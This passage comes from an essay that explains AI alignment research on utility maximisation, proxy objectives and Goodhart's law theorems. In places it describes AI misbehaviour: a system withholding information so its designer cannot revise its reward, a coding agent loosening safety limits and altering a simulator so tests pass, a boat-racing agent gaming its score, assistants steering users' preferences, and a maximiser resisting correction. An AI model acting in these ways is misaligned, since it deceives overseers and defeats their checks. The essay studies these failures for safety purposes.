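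Gaps cause more trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Caspar Hare's puzzle, applied to the two careers, compares two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives the legal career on heads and the musical career on tails, with a small bonus either way. The second gives the musical career on heads and the legal career on tails, with no bonus. However the coin lands, the first gamble's result is not better than the second's, because the bonus is too small to settle the choice between careers. Yet the first gamble offers the same careers at the same odds plus a bonus, so Hare thinks one should take it. A machine that allows for gaps therefore needs a further rule for risky choices, while a utility function handles such choices automatically.

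An AI careers adviser that maximised a single score would rank one option above the others in almost every hard choice, and might push an undecided student towards law because it scored a fraction of a point higher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of systems that manipulate people who have not yet formed a preference into the careers the systems are programmed to rank highest.

None of this rules out searching for good options. Amartya Sen distinguishes choosing an option that is at least as good as every other from choosing one that no other option beats. An adviser could score income and artistic fulfilment separately, discard any career that another beats on both, and let the student choose among the rest. The adviser would still be optimising, and an error in either score could mislead it. The careers example is therefore a much stronger objection to forcing several values into one number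 than to optimisation itself.

### What the number would measure

Even someone who thinks every choice has a best answer must decide what "best" means. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes several things an AI system might align with. Suppose a smoker tells a shopping assistant to order "the usual".

| Target | What the assistant tries to do | What it might do for the smoker |
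|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the user literally says | search for a product called "the usual" |
| Expressed intentions | what the user means | order the usual cigarettes |
| Revealed preferences | what the user's behaviour shows they prefer | reorder before the packet runs out, without being asked |
| Informed preferences | what the user would want if rational and informed | order nicotine patches, if the smoker would then want to quit |
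| Interests | what is objectively good for the user | refuse to order cigarettes |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | also consider the children who breathe the smoke |

Gabriel finds problems with each of the simpler targets. Following instructions literally can bring disaster, as it did for King Midas, and people can intend things that are irrational, misinformed or cruel. A machine can observe revealed preferences, but many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, and ordinary choices reveal little about what people would want in an emergency. People also want things that harm them and want to control how others live. Those who have known only hardship may ask for little because they have learned not to expect more.

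David Hume argued that a well-informed person who reasons perfectly about means can still have terrible goals. Some philosophers hold that reason also rules out worthless goals, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which goals it approves. There is less disagreement about what is in a person's interest, since most people accept that health, shelter, education and friendship are parts of a good life. But something can be in a person's interest without being what they ought to do.

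The targets that are easiest to count are among the hardest to justify. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, but notes that developers still rely heavily on preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes how the original aim can get lost inside an organisation: a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes "engagement metrics" for the recommender system, "daily active users" for the company and quarterly revenue for the market.

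Gabriel's objections concern what an objective should contain. Someone could accept them all and still hope to write a utility function for well-being. If that worked, the problem with a system that maximised clicks would be that it had the wrong objective, and maximising the right one would be harmless.

### Preferences as evidence

AI research has mostly used preferences anyway. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. By their count, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% relied on utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly. About 91% did not identify a specific group whose values the system should follow.

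Smart and colleagues' method partly explains these figures. They began with four influential papers, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, and sampled papers that cite them. As they acknowledge, maximising utility is built into training from human feedback, so a high share was predictable. Some of their other findings are shaky. Two readers of the same paper agreed about 84% of the time on whether it used utility maximisation, but only 51% of the time on whether it treated values as fixed or changing. Their estimate that 53% of the papers treat values as fixed therefore deserves little weight.

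Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the fullest argument against making preferences the target. A preference ranks one option above another without giving the reason. Two people may choose the same film, one because it is funny and the other because it is short. Their preference is identical, but they would want different recommendations tomorrow. The reasons involve concepts such as honesty, beauty and health, which both describe and evaluate a thing. People construct their preferences from these values, so a system that learns only the preferences may generalise badly to new choices.

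Learning preferences from behaviour also requires a theory of human error. A common assumption is that someone chooses option *c* with probability proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of *c*). When β is zero the person chooses at random, and when β is large they nearly always choose the best option. This treats mistakes as random, whereas people make systematic ones, such as fearing losses more than they value equal gains. A program could try to learn the mistakes along with the preferences. But Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that even favouring simple explanations doesn't rule out absurd ones, such as that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences.

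Preferences also change, and an assistant can cause the change. Suppose a general assistant earns reward on every task and adds up the total. If it typically gets nine points for a spelling check and three for a tax return, it does best by persuading its user to ask for spelling checks. Giving each task its own reward doesn't help, since the assistant still gains by moving from one task to another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest making the system's preferences deliberately incomplete, so that it would try to do each task well but have no preference about which task it is given. They intend these gaps, which a utility function can't represent, as a safety feature, but admit that it is unclear how to build them into large systems.

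As a broader alternative, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with norms suited to its social role, which the people it affects should negotiate. On this view, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, who admits uncertainty about what the user wants, leaves hard choices to the user and refuses to help the user hurt others. They think current training is already closer to this than its description suggests, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they would enjoy it. They also accept single-number rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade price against quality.

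Training would still involve optimisation if developers adopted norms as the target, because they would have to score how well a model followed them. The model might learn to look like a good assistant to whoever did the scoring. But the trained system would no longer have to treat a user's life as a quantity to increase.

### The gaps in a contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reach a similar conclusion from the economics of contracts. In their example of a contract for peas, law and custom supply the terms that people leave out, and neighbours may help enforce those terms by refusing to deal with anyone who cheats.

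A reward function can cause problems because it assigns a value to every combination of situation and action, including those its designer never considered and had no opinion about. If the designer of a cleaning robot forgets about wedding rings, the robot loses no reward for sweeping one into the bin.

People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose. If they expect to learn more later, they may plan to renegotiate or let a judge settle the matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI designers face the same choice between fixing a reward now and waiting for better information. But renegotiation requires a partner who will accept new terms. If an advanced system predicts that its designer will rewrite its reward, it may withhold information to keep the old one. Unlike human workers, who bring their own interests to a job, a machine starts with the goal its designer gave it, so conflict arises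 where that goal differs from what the designer wanted.

According to this argument, misalignment comes from optimising an objective literally, without regard for the surrounding society. This applies most clearly to a system that learns only from a hand-written reward. A language model has also learned from a vast amount of human writing, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think such models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative words. A model that has read about lost wedding rings might correctly fill in what its reward left out about them.

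### Many people, one system

The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 how a single number might represent a whole society. Suppose each person, and the AI, meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Suppose also that they share the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Then the AI's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

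The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person they would turn out to be should treat each possibility as equally likely. But if individuals have incomplete preferences, they have no utility functions to add together.

Travis LaCroix, in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, doubts that a better formula could resolve misalignment. LaCroix counts flawed objectives, unequal information, and conflicts between the people a system serves or affects as sources of misalignment, and fixing one may leave the others untouched. In LaCroix's example, police want to reduce crime and use a program to decide where to send patrols. Since nobody can observe future crime, the program learns from past arrests, which partly reflect where the police have already been.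 More patrols in an area lead to more arrests there, so the program sends still more patrols. The area's residents suffer most from the error and have the least access to the system.

LaCroix argues that even a perfect objective would not be enough if people couldn't check what the system was doing or if it benefited one group while harming another. He concludes that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed to align it, and that institutions have to keep answering these questions. Alignment should be easier for a narrow system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, than for a general chatbot used by people with conflicting values.

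LaCroix also holds that nobody can measure the degree of misalignment for complex goals, even in principle, since a reliable measure of the gap between a proxy and the true goal would let us build a better proxy. This seems too strong, because the owner of a robot that polishes clean boards can see that it has failed without being able to measure everything that makes a home pleasant.

In *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, a review of LaCroix's 2025 book, Nyrup (2026) accepts the part of the analogy with economics that concerns objectives but doubts the rest. A human employee usually knows more than the employer about their own conduct, while an AI system may have no access to such facts about itself. Nyrup also imagines a child killed in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips. Her death is a grave injustice, but it is odd to describe it as a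 delegation problem because she was excluded from any delegation of tasks to an AI. Nyrup would reserve the term "value alignment problem" for mistaken objectives. Flawed objectives would then explain all misalignment by definition, and the harms that LaCroix attributes to secrecy and unequal power would need another name.

### Can a reward express any goal?

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, David Silver and others argued in 2021 that any task an intelligent agent can accomplish can be framed as maximising reward. In the standard version of this framing, the agent gets a reward at each step that depends on its current situation and action, and it tries to maximise the total.

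A reward that depends only on the current situation cannot always capture a goal such as keeping a promise. Whether giving a friend £20 on Friday keeps a promise depends on what you said on Monday. If the description of Friday's situation leaves out Monday's conversation, keeping the promise and giving a gift must get the same reward. David Abel and colleagues in 2021, and Michael Bowling and colleagues in 2023, stated more formally what the description of a situation must include for such rewards to work.

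Other formal results add to the list of exceptions. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2023) proved that rewards of the standard form cannot express most goals of three kinds: those that balance several objectives, those that treat risk in a special way, and those that concern what remains possible, such as always being able to return to the starting point. Silviu Pitis (2023) found a related problem when one machine serves objectives with different degrees of patience. Suppose it works for a patient person and an impatient one. A compromise they accept on Monday gives the patient person relatively more influence over Friday, because on Monday the impatient one cares less about Friday. To keep to that compromise on Friday, the machine has to remember when it began.

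A defender can reply that the machine should record its whole history and assign a utility to it. This handles the promise but makes the claim much less informative. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, a function that values apples more than oranges explains the purchases, but so does one that assigns one to that exact sequence and zero to everything else. Even an object that does nothing maximises some function. If any behaviour counts as maximising, calling a failure "optimisation" does not explain it. To blame optimisation, one has to show that the system or its training was selecting for something more specific.

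### Leaving the objective open

The machine that Russell proposes is uncertain about what humans prefer, but it is still a maximiser, because its goal is to satisfy those preferences as far as possible. Researchers model this as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine work towards the same reward but only the person knows what it is.

A calculation shows why such a machine might ask permission. Suppose a cleaning robot is deciding in the evening whether to run at four the next morning. It estimates a 90% chance that its owner would be pleased, which is worth 10 points, and a 10% chance that the noise would wake a baby, which is worth −40. If it goes ahead without asking, its expected score is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 points. If it asks first, and the owner knows the answer, it runs only in the good case, and its expected score is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot asks, and accepts a refusal,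 because doing so maximises its expected score. A robot that was certain its owner would be pleased would gain nothing by asking. On Russell's diagnosis, the danger comes from optimising an objective that the machine treats as certain.

The result depends on how reliable the owner is. If the owner gives the wrong answer a third of the time, asking is worth only about 4.7 points, so the robot does better to go ahead without permission. The robot must also consider the right possibilities. If it assigns zero probability to a baby being in the house, it has no reason to ask. The owner's refusal can also be a poor guide to what the owner wants when the two have different information, such as when the robot can see that the baby is spending the night elsewhere and the owner has forgotten.

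Designing a machine to be uncertain about the right number also relies on the assumption that there is one. Such a machine would treat the indecision of Raz's musician as evidence of a hidden number. After enough questions, it might become confident in its estimate and start recommending law. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that uncertainty about the objective may make a maximiser safer, and they want a good assistant to have that uncertainty. They also want the assistant to recognise when neither option is better, give the person the information they need and leave the decision to them.

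## When maximising a proxy does harm: the theorems

Suppose that, despite these doubts, a correct utility function exists, and a machine's makers write down something close to it. Their small mistake might do little harm, or it might do a great deal once the machine starts maximising. Several groups of researchers have tried to prove which is true, and most of the remaining disagreement is about the assumptions in their proofs.

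### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world as a list of numerical attributes that people want more of. True utility and cost both rise with every attribute, and limited resources rule out states above a certain cost. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The makers give the machine a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

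Their example is a service that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

To illustrate this with different numbers from the paper's, suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the service starts out diverse and pleasant but earns little.

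| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest true utility | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back where it began | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, giving up a little diversity frees enough resources for about seven times as much revenue, which is an excellent trade. By the third row, the same sacrifice yields only a seventh as much revenue. The machine makes both trades because the proxy doesn't include diversity. The final step raises the proxy by about 0.1 and lowers true utility by nearly 2 points.

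Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If diversity were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase revenue and score higher, so the process would not have settled. Russell remarked that optimisers "often" push omitted variables to extremes. In this model they always do, because every attribute draws on the same limited resources.

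### When the losses have no limit

In the ranking example the harm is modest, since utility ends up 1.9 points below where it began. Lowering the floors wouldn't increase the harm. A diversity of −5 uses as many resources as a diversity of 5, because both square to 25, so the machine would still stop at 0. For unlimited harm, an attribute must be able to fall a very long way, and the machine must keep saving resources as the attribute falls.

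Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a simpler example that meets these requirements. People care about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*. Utility is *x* + *y*, a state is possible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. If beauty cannot fall below 0, the machine lowers it to 0 and raises happiness to about 4.25, so utility is also about 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, happiness rises to about 4.32 and utility drops to about −5.7. If beauty can fall to −1,000, happiness is still about 4.32 and utility is about −996. However low the floor is, the machine lowers beauty to it, even though this raises happiness by less than a tenth of a point compared with a floor of 0.

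Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the general condition. For every level of utility, however low, the states that are feasible with the available resources and at least that good must form a compact set. Here, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. If the condition holds, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, provided some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If it fails, there is an incomplete proxy that a machine could maximise while utility kept returning to an acceptable level. One way to meet the condition is diminishing returns, where each further unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resources it uses.

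Neth thinks this condition is too weak because it doesn't guarantee any harm if the floors are high. For example, with a floor of 0, someone who starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty has a utility of 4, which the machine raises to 4.25. Neth also thinks the condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, and a proxy can surely do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

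Neth suggests a different condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's state. The first theorem then implies that fully maximising the proxy must leave people worse off than they started. Neth's example is a university department that maximises the number of papers it publishes. Publishing more papers of slightly less significance may be a good trade, but if significance falls to the minimum, no number of papers makes up for it.

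This condition seems to explain better why proxies fail, since it depends on what the proxy leaves out and doesn't require unlimited disaster. But it is still stronger than necessary. The ranking service above doesn't meet it, because a state with no community well-being and 5.8 of everything else has a utility of 17.3, higher than the starting 16. Maximising the proxy still does harm there, because it reduces two attributes to zero at once.

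These results describe the eventual outcome of maximisation. Without further assumptions about how it gets there, they don't establish when the decline begins, which could be at the first step or after decades of improvement.

### Stopping, or changing the proxy

One remedy in the model is for the machine to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that a suitable proxy would rise only when true utility rose. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard to do when the set of attributes is large and unknown.

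The makers could also revise the proxy as they go. In the worst case this doesn't help, because a machine might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could react. But small steps are guaranteed to help if the machine never wastes resources, the proxy always contains the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use, and people can update the proxy before the machine has gone too far. The last condition is close to Wiener's point about speed. In the ranking example, the makers would promote revenue and engagement until all four attributes reached 5, and then stop.

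Neth objects that to do this, the makers would have to know how much each attribute matters at every stage, and they were using a proxy because they couldn't measure that. Neth more modestly suggests maximising the best available proxy and stopping when things get worse. This requires only a rough sense of whether life is improving, though the damage may come late or have several possible causes. The machine also has to let people switch it off.

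### Proxies that leave nothing out

Neth calls a proxy that omits attributes a subset proxy, and points out that there are other kinds. A proxy might include everything that matters but weigh it wrongly, or it might measure something people don't care about at all but hope will correlate with something they do care about. The proof about floors doesn't cover wrong weights, but it does cover the last kind, because it only requires the proxy to rise with whatever it measures.

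In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) assume that training has made a machine care about every attribute people care about, but with the wrong weights, so that it trades them off at different rates than people would. They call a state efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. If people would hate one of these efficient states, some proxy that values every attribute will lead the machine to it.

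Their example is a restaurant run by an AI that values both the number of meals and the satisfaction of customers. On a fixed budget, it can buy good ingredients for a few meals or cheap ones for many. Serving as many meals as possible to very dissatisfied customers is efficient in this sense, because better food would mean fewer meals. An AI that values satisfaction, but not enough, could therefore choose to do this.

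Wrong weights can do more harm than omitting attributes. If the ranking service's proxy includes all four attributes but counts revenue 20 times as heavily as each of the others, revenue ends near 10 and the rest near 0.5, for a true utility of about 11.5. The proxy that ignored diversity and well-being ended at 14.1. Adding the missing terms to an objective therefore does not guarantee a better result, though a proxy that includes every attribute does steer towards states that waste nothing.

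### One wrong entry in a table

Cross and colleagues also study errors that are rare rather than systematic. In their example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People want both trains to go straight. One turn causes a delay, and two turns cause a crash.

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
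| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees with people about three of the four settings, but if it maximises, it crashes the trains. The stronger the optimisation, the more likely a crash becomes. In a model that Cross and colleagues use for illustration, an optimiser makes each state more likely in proportion to exp(*k* × its score), where *k* is the optimiser's power. If the four settings start out equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25% when *k* is 0, 31% when *k* is 1, 70% when *k* is 10 and over 99% when *k* is 50.

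They prove that if people regard no state as perfect, a test that tolerates even one disagreement can pass an AI that gives its highest rating to the state people like least. Ten switches have 1,024 settings and 20 have more than a million, so checking every setting quickly becomes impractical. They also show that if the world varies continuously and people's values vary smoothly, a harmful proxy exists no matter how strict the test is. They construct one by adding a spike to the true values at the worst state, so thin that random sampling will almost never land on it.

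The spike in the proxy's error is narrow but as high as possible, so these results concern an AI that is rarely wrong, but wildly wrong when it is. They don't show that an AI whose values are slightly off everywhere will cause a disaster. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that testing the worst state would rule out a completely catastrophic proxy, though not one that is nearly as bad.

They also say they have proved only that harmful proxies exist. They call the proxy with the spike "not particularly natural", and expect that under a strict test most natural proxies would serve people well. Estimating how likely a harmful proxy is would require knowing which value functions training tends to produce. Evidence suggests that training favours simple functions, but they could not derive a probability from this without further assumptions.

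### Selecting for a noisy score

Another group of theorems treats the proxy as a noisy measurement of the goal. Each option in a large pool, such as the answers a chatbot might give, has a true value (the goal) and a proxy score equal to that value plus an error. Only options that score above a threshold are kept, and a higher threshold means more optimisation pressure.

Suppose first that the goal and the error are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. By symmetry, each contributes half of any high score on average. The top 1% of options have an average score of about 3.8 and an average goal of 1.9. For the top one in a million, the figures are 7.0 and 3.5. Stricter selection keeps finding better options, even though their scores are double their true values. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's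 law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that, with normal distributions, the goal still rises without limit even when the error is related to it, provided the goal varies more than the error. In this case, which the paper calls "benign", the correlation between score and goal approaches zero among the highest scorers, so the score no longer helps to choose between them.

The outcome changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a standard example. Suppose the goal value is still normally distributed, but the chance that the error exceeds *x* is 1/*x*³. An error above 10 then occurs once in 1,000 options, and a goal value above 10 about once in 10²³. Almost every very high score therefore comes from a huge error, and the option's goal value is no better than average.

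Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's, then as the selection threshold rises, the goal's average value returns to what it would have been without selection. If the error is independent of the goal and has a light enough tail, and the goal has no upper limit, its average value instead rises without limit.

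Kwa and colleagues mainly study a safeguard that developers use when they train language models on human ratings. Developers subtract from the model's score a penalty for how far its outputs have moved from those of the original model, measured by KL divergence. If scores are heavy-tailed, a model could behave like the original almost all the time and very occasionally produce an output with an extremely high score. Its average score could then be as high as you like and its penalty close to zero, even though it was no more useful than the original. Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist, but they think training is more likely to move the model a long way from the original than to settle on one of them.

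They also tested two openly available reward models, programs that predict human ratings. They scored tens of thousands of texts and searched for ones with extreme scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which is somewhat reassuring, though nobody can search every possible text.

The assumption that the error is independent of the goal is harder to defend. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it, and they suspect this is why experimenters have seen usefulness fall under heavy optimisation even when scores look light-tailed. In one of their examples, goal values are normally distributed and each option's score equals its goal value, except that options with goal values between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a variance of 4 added to their scores. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every goal value, but nearly all the highest scores belong to the options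 with errors, so strict selection cannot push the average goal value above 1.

### From wasted effort to harm

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. In one of the paper's cases, the goal's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the proxy's error is independent of it and follows a power law, a very heavy-tailed distribution. As selection on the proxy tightens, the average goal value first climbs towards 1 and then falls back to 0.5, the average with no selection. Selecting past the peak is therefore harmful compared with stopping there, but on average it is never worse than picking at random.

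They also estimate when to stop. With errors of this kind, they suggest keeping no fewer than about the top 14% of options, even when the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.99 across all the options. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

Selection can do worse than chance only if the error depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors tend to go with low goals. The goal averages 1 before selection, and its average after selection falls towards 0, the worst possible value, as the threshold rises. Oddly, it falls faster when the errors have lighter tails. At a threshold of 100, the average is about 1/10,000 with one tail setting and about a millionth with a slightly lighter tail. The thickness of the tail therefore doesn't determine how much harm selection does.

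El-Mhamdi and Hoang find a case in which maximising a proxy does unlimited harm. Extreme errors in the proxy are more common among worse options, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, which makes the proxy seem equally reliable for good and bad options. As selection for high proxy scores tightens, the average value of the goal among the selected options falls towards minus infinity.

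| Goal | Error | What happens to the average goal as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, same variance, independent | Rises without limit, at half the score |
| Light-tailed | Much heavier-tailed, independent | Returns to its starting average |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then returns to its starting average |
| Never negative | Heavy-tailed, larger where the goal is low | Falls to its minimum |
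| No lower limit | Heavy-tailed, most extreme where the goal is worst | Falls without limit |

It is easy to think of a proxy that behaves like the last two rows, though they may look contrived. For example, a count of clicks overstates a headline's value most when the headline is a lie designed to attract clicks. Anything that scores well by gaming a proxy will tend to combine a large error with little real value.

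An algorithm may also create the dependence by changing the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose designers underestimate how strongly past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across the 100,000 settings they tried, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The setting that scored highest on the measure gave a satisfaction of 986, against 56,539 for the best available. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the simulation as suggestive, not compelling, evidence about real systems.

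### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information an objective must contain before it is safe to maximise. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only the outcome, and deontological if it scores the actions themselves, for example by rewarding a machine for imitating a person. Scoring outcomes is attractive because a designer can reward a machine for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

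In their model, the designer has a true reward for every outcome and conveys some information about it, from which the machine gets a proxy reward. The machine then learns how the world works and chooses the course of action with the highest expected proxy reward. They count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The first is the value of acting with no knowledge of the world or of what people want, and the second is the value of maximising an arbitrary reward with full knowledge of the world.

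Random behaviour is safe in this model because it takes skill to bring about anything unusual. The paper's example is a humanoid robot. If an untrained network controls its joints, the robot falls over and lies there. If the network is superintelligent and maximises a random function of what the robot's camera sees, it may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Similarly, a coding agent that makes random changes to an electricity grid's software would probably fail to get any of them accepted. A highly capable agent, rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests, might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass.

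This is plausible for many settings, but they assume it rather than prove it. A machine that already controls the valves of a chemical plant could do a lot of damage by acting at random.

Their main theorem puts a lower bound on the information that a safe proxy must contain:

information ≥ (1 / attainability) × D

Attainability is the highest average chance that a capable machine could bring about one particular outcome it aims at. It matters because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, and so must in effect supply a long list of acceptable alternatives. D measures how far the safety threshold is above what an arbitrary objective would achieve, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

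Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound is prohibitive in practice, because describing one future of a software system might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of entries. But the bound depends on how much information it takes to pick out a safe outcome, which can be far less than it takes to describe one in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, 20 bits are enough to pick one out. With made-up values of 0.5 for the safety threshold, 0.01 for the value of the arbitrary objective, and one in a billion for attainability, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes. Lowering attainability to one in a million billion raises the bound to about 290 terabytes. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the theorem doesn't establish that safe objectives are out of reach.

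The theorem also assumes that the reward for one outcome carries no information about the reward for any other. Human values don't fit this assumption, because someone who learns that people dislike a blackout in March can guess how they would feel about one in April. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share a reward, but the groups must still be unrelated to one another. They argue that the bound stays large if similar outcomes are also possible in the same circumstances. The result doesn't cover a learner that could generalise from one group to the next, as people do.

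Their last theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. However little information the proxy contains, some proxy optimised to some limited degree does better than acting blindly. This requires only that some of the best blind strategies turn out better than others in the real world, so that even a crude proxy can help choose between them. In the model, the machine is free to favour high proxy rewards but is penalised for straying from the blind strategies. The penalty on KL divergence and stopping training early are practical versions of this. The theorem guarantees that a suitable limit exists, but the designer still has to find it.

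### Choosing at random among good options

If the last stretch of maximisation does the damage, one could build a machine that stops short of it. Jessica Taylor proposed such a design, the quantiliser, in 2016. Cross and colleagues describe it as selecting from the top fraction *q* of actions rather than just the best one. The basic version ranks actions by the proxy and picks at random from, say, the top 10%.

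Suppose a railway has 1,024 switch settings, and one of them is a disaster that the proxy wrongly ranks first. A maximiser chooses it every time. A quantiliser with *q* at 10% chooses at random from the top 102 or so settings, so it picks the disaster about 1% of the time. In general, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as under random choice, so a quantiliser is safe only if random choice rarely leads to disaster. At the junction with four settings, a quantiliser that used the top half would choose between going straight on and crashing, and crash half the time.

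If the quantiliser on the larger railway made a new choice every day, with a 1% risk of disaster each time, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 days would be about 63%. A larger *q* reduces both the risk and the benefit.

The theorems about noisy scores also apply to quantilising, which chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction *q* of options, so they help to show when it will work. If the errors are independent and normal, a smaller *q* is always better. If the errors follow a power law, the benefit peaks and then disappears as *q* shrinks. A designer therefore needs to know the shape of the errors to choose *q*.

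Quantilisers still optimise, but they search less hard than a maximiser and can be useful with the same imperfect proxy. This shows that the danger in these models comes from maximising the proxy too hard. Cross and colleagues see such designs as one possible way forward, partly because a maximiser might try to prevent people from correcting it.

### Whether trained systems maximise anything

The theorems all assume a machine that searches for high scores and succeeds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine reaches the highest possible proxy score or gets arbitrarily close to it. Marklund and colleagues' machine has an accurate model of its environment and picks the best strategy. Neth notes that modelling AI systems as utility maximisers is controversial, but sets the question aside.

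Training may not produce a machine like this. *Take Goodhart Seriously* divides the gap between a trained model and a perfect maximiser of its objective into three parts. The network may be unable to represent the best solution, its training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet, and training stops before finding the best weights. *Take Goodhart Seriously* still concludes that strong optimisation will probably lead to severe failures under Goodhart's law, and calls for a limit on optimisation. That argument needs a further step, because theorems about machines that maximise their objective don't directly describe a trained model that falls short of doing so.

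The theorems may describe training, since El-Mhamdi and Hoang allow the options in the pool to be a network's possible weights. But gradient descent changes one network in small steps rather than sampling networks at random and keeping the top scorers, and nobody has shown that the errors it encounters have the tails or the dependence that the harmful cases require.

Marklund and colleagues state in their abstract that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces. In their conclusion, however, they acknowledge that developers often stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed weights, which is "not explicitly optimizing a consequentialist objective". Such a model might still behave as if it were optimising one. No theorem about maximisers can show whether a particular trained network is a maximiser, and Marklund and colleagues leave it to future work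 to establish when a model with fixed weights is safe.

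## Experiments in which a flawed objective was optimised

Experimenters can choose an objective they know to be flawed, increase the optimisation pressure, and measure whether the results get worse. They can do this without knowing whether a trained network is a maximiser.

In a well-known early case from 2016, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but the agent scored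 on average 20% more than human players.

The objective was clearly at fault, because circling scored more than finishing. DeepMind (2020) blames reward shaping, which means giving an agent extra rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. The points for targets changed which strategy was best, so a better optimiser would still not have finished the race. But we can't tell from one agent in one game how the harm varies with the strength of optimisation.

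OpenAI thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Language model developers later adopted human feedback on a large scale. Because people are too slow and expensive to rate every output, developers optimise against a reward model's predictions of human ratings, so the score is again a proxy.

### A large model in place of people

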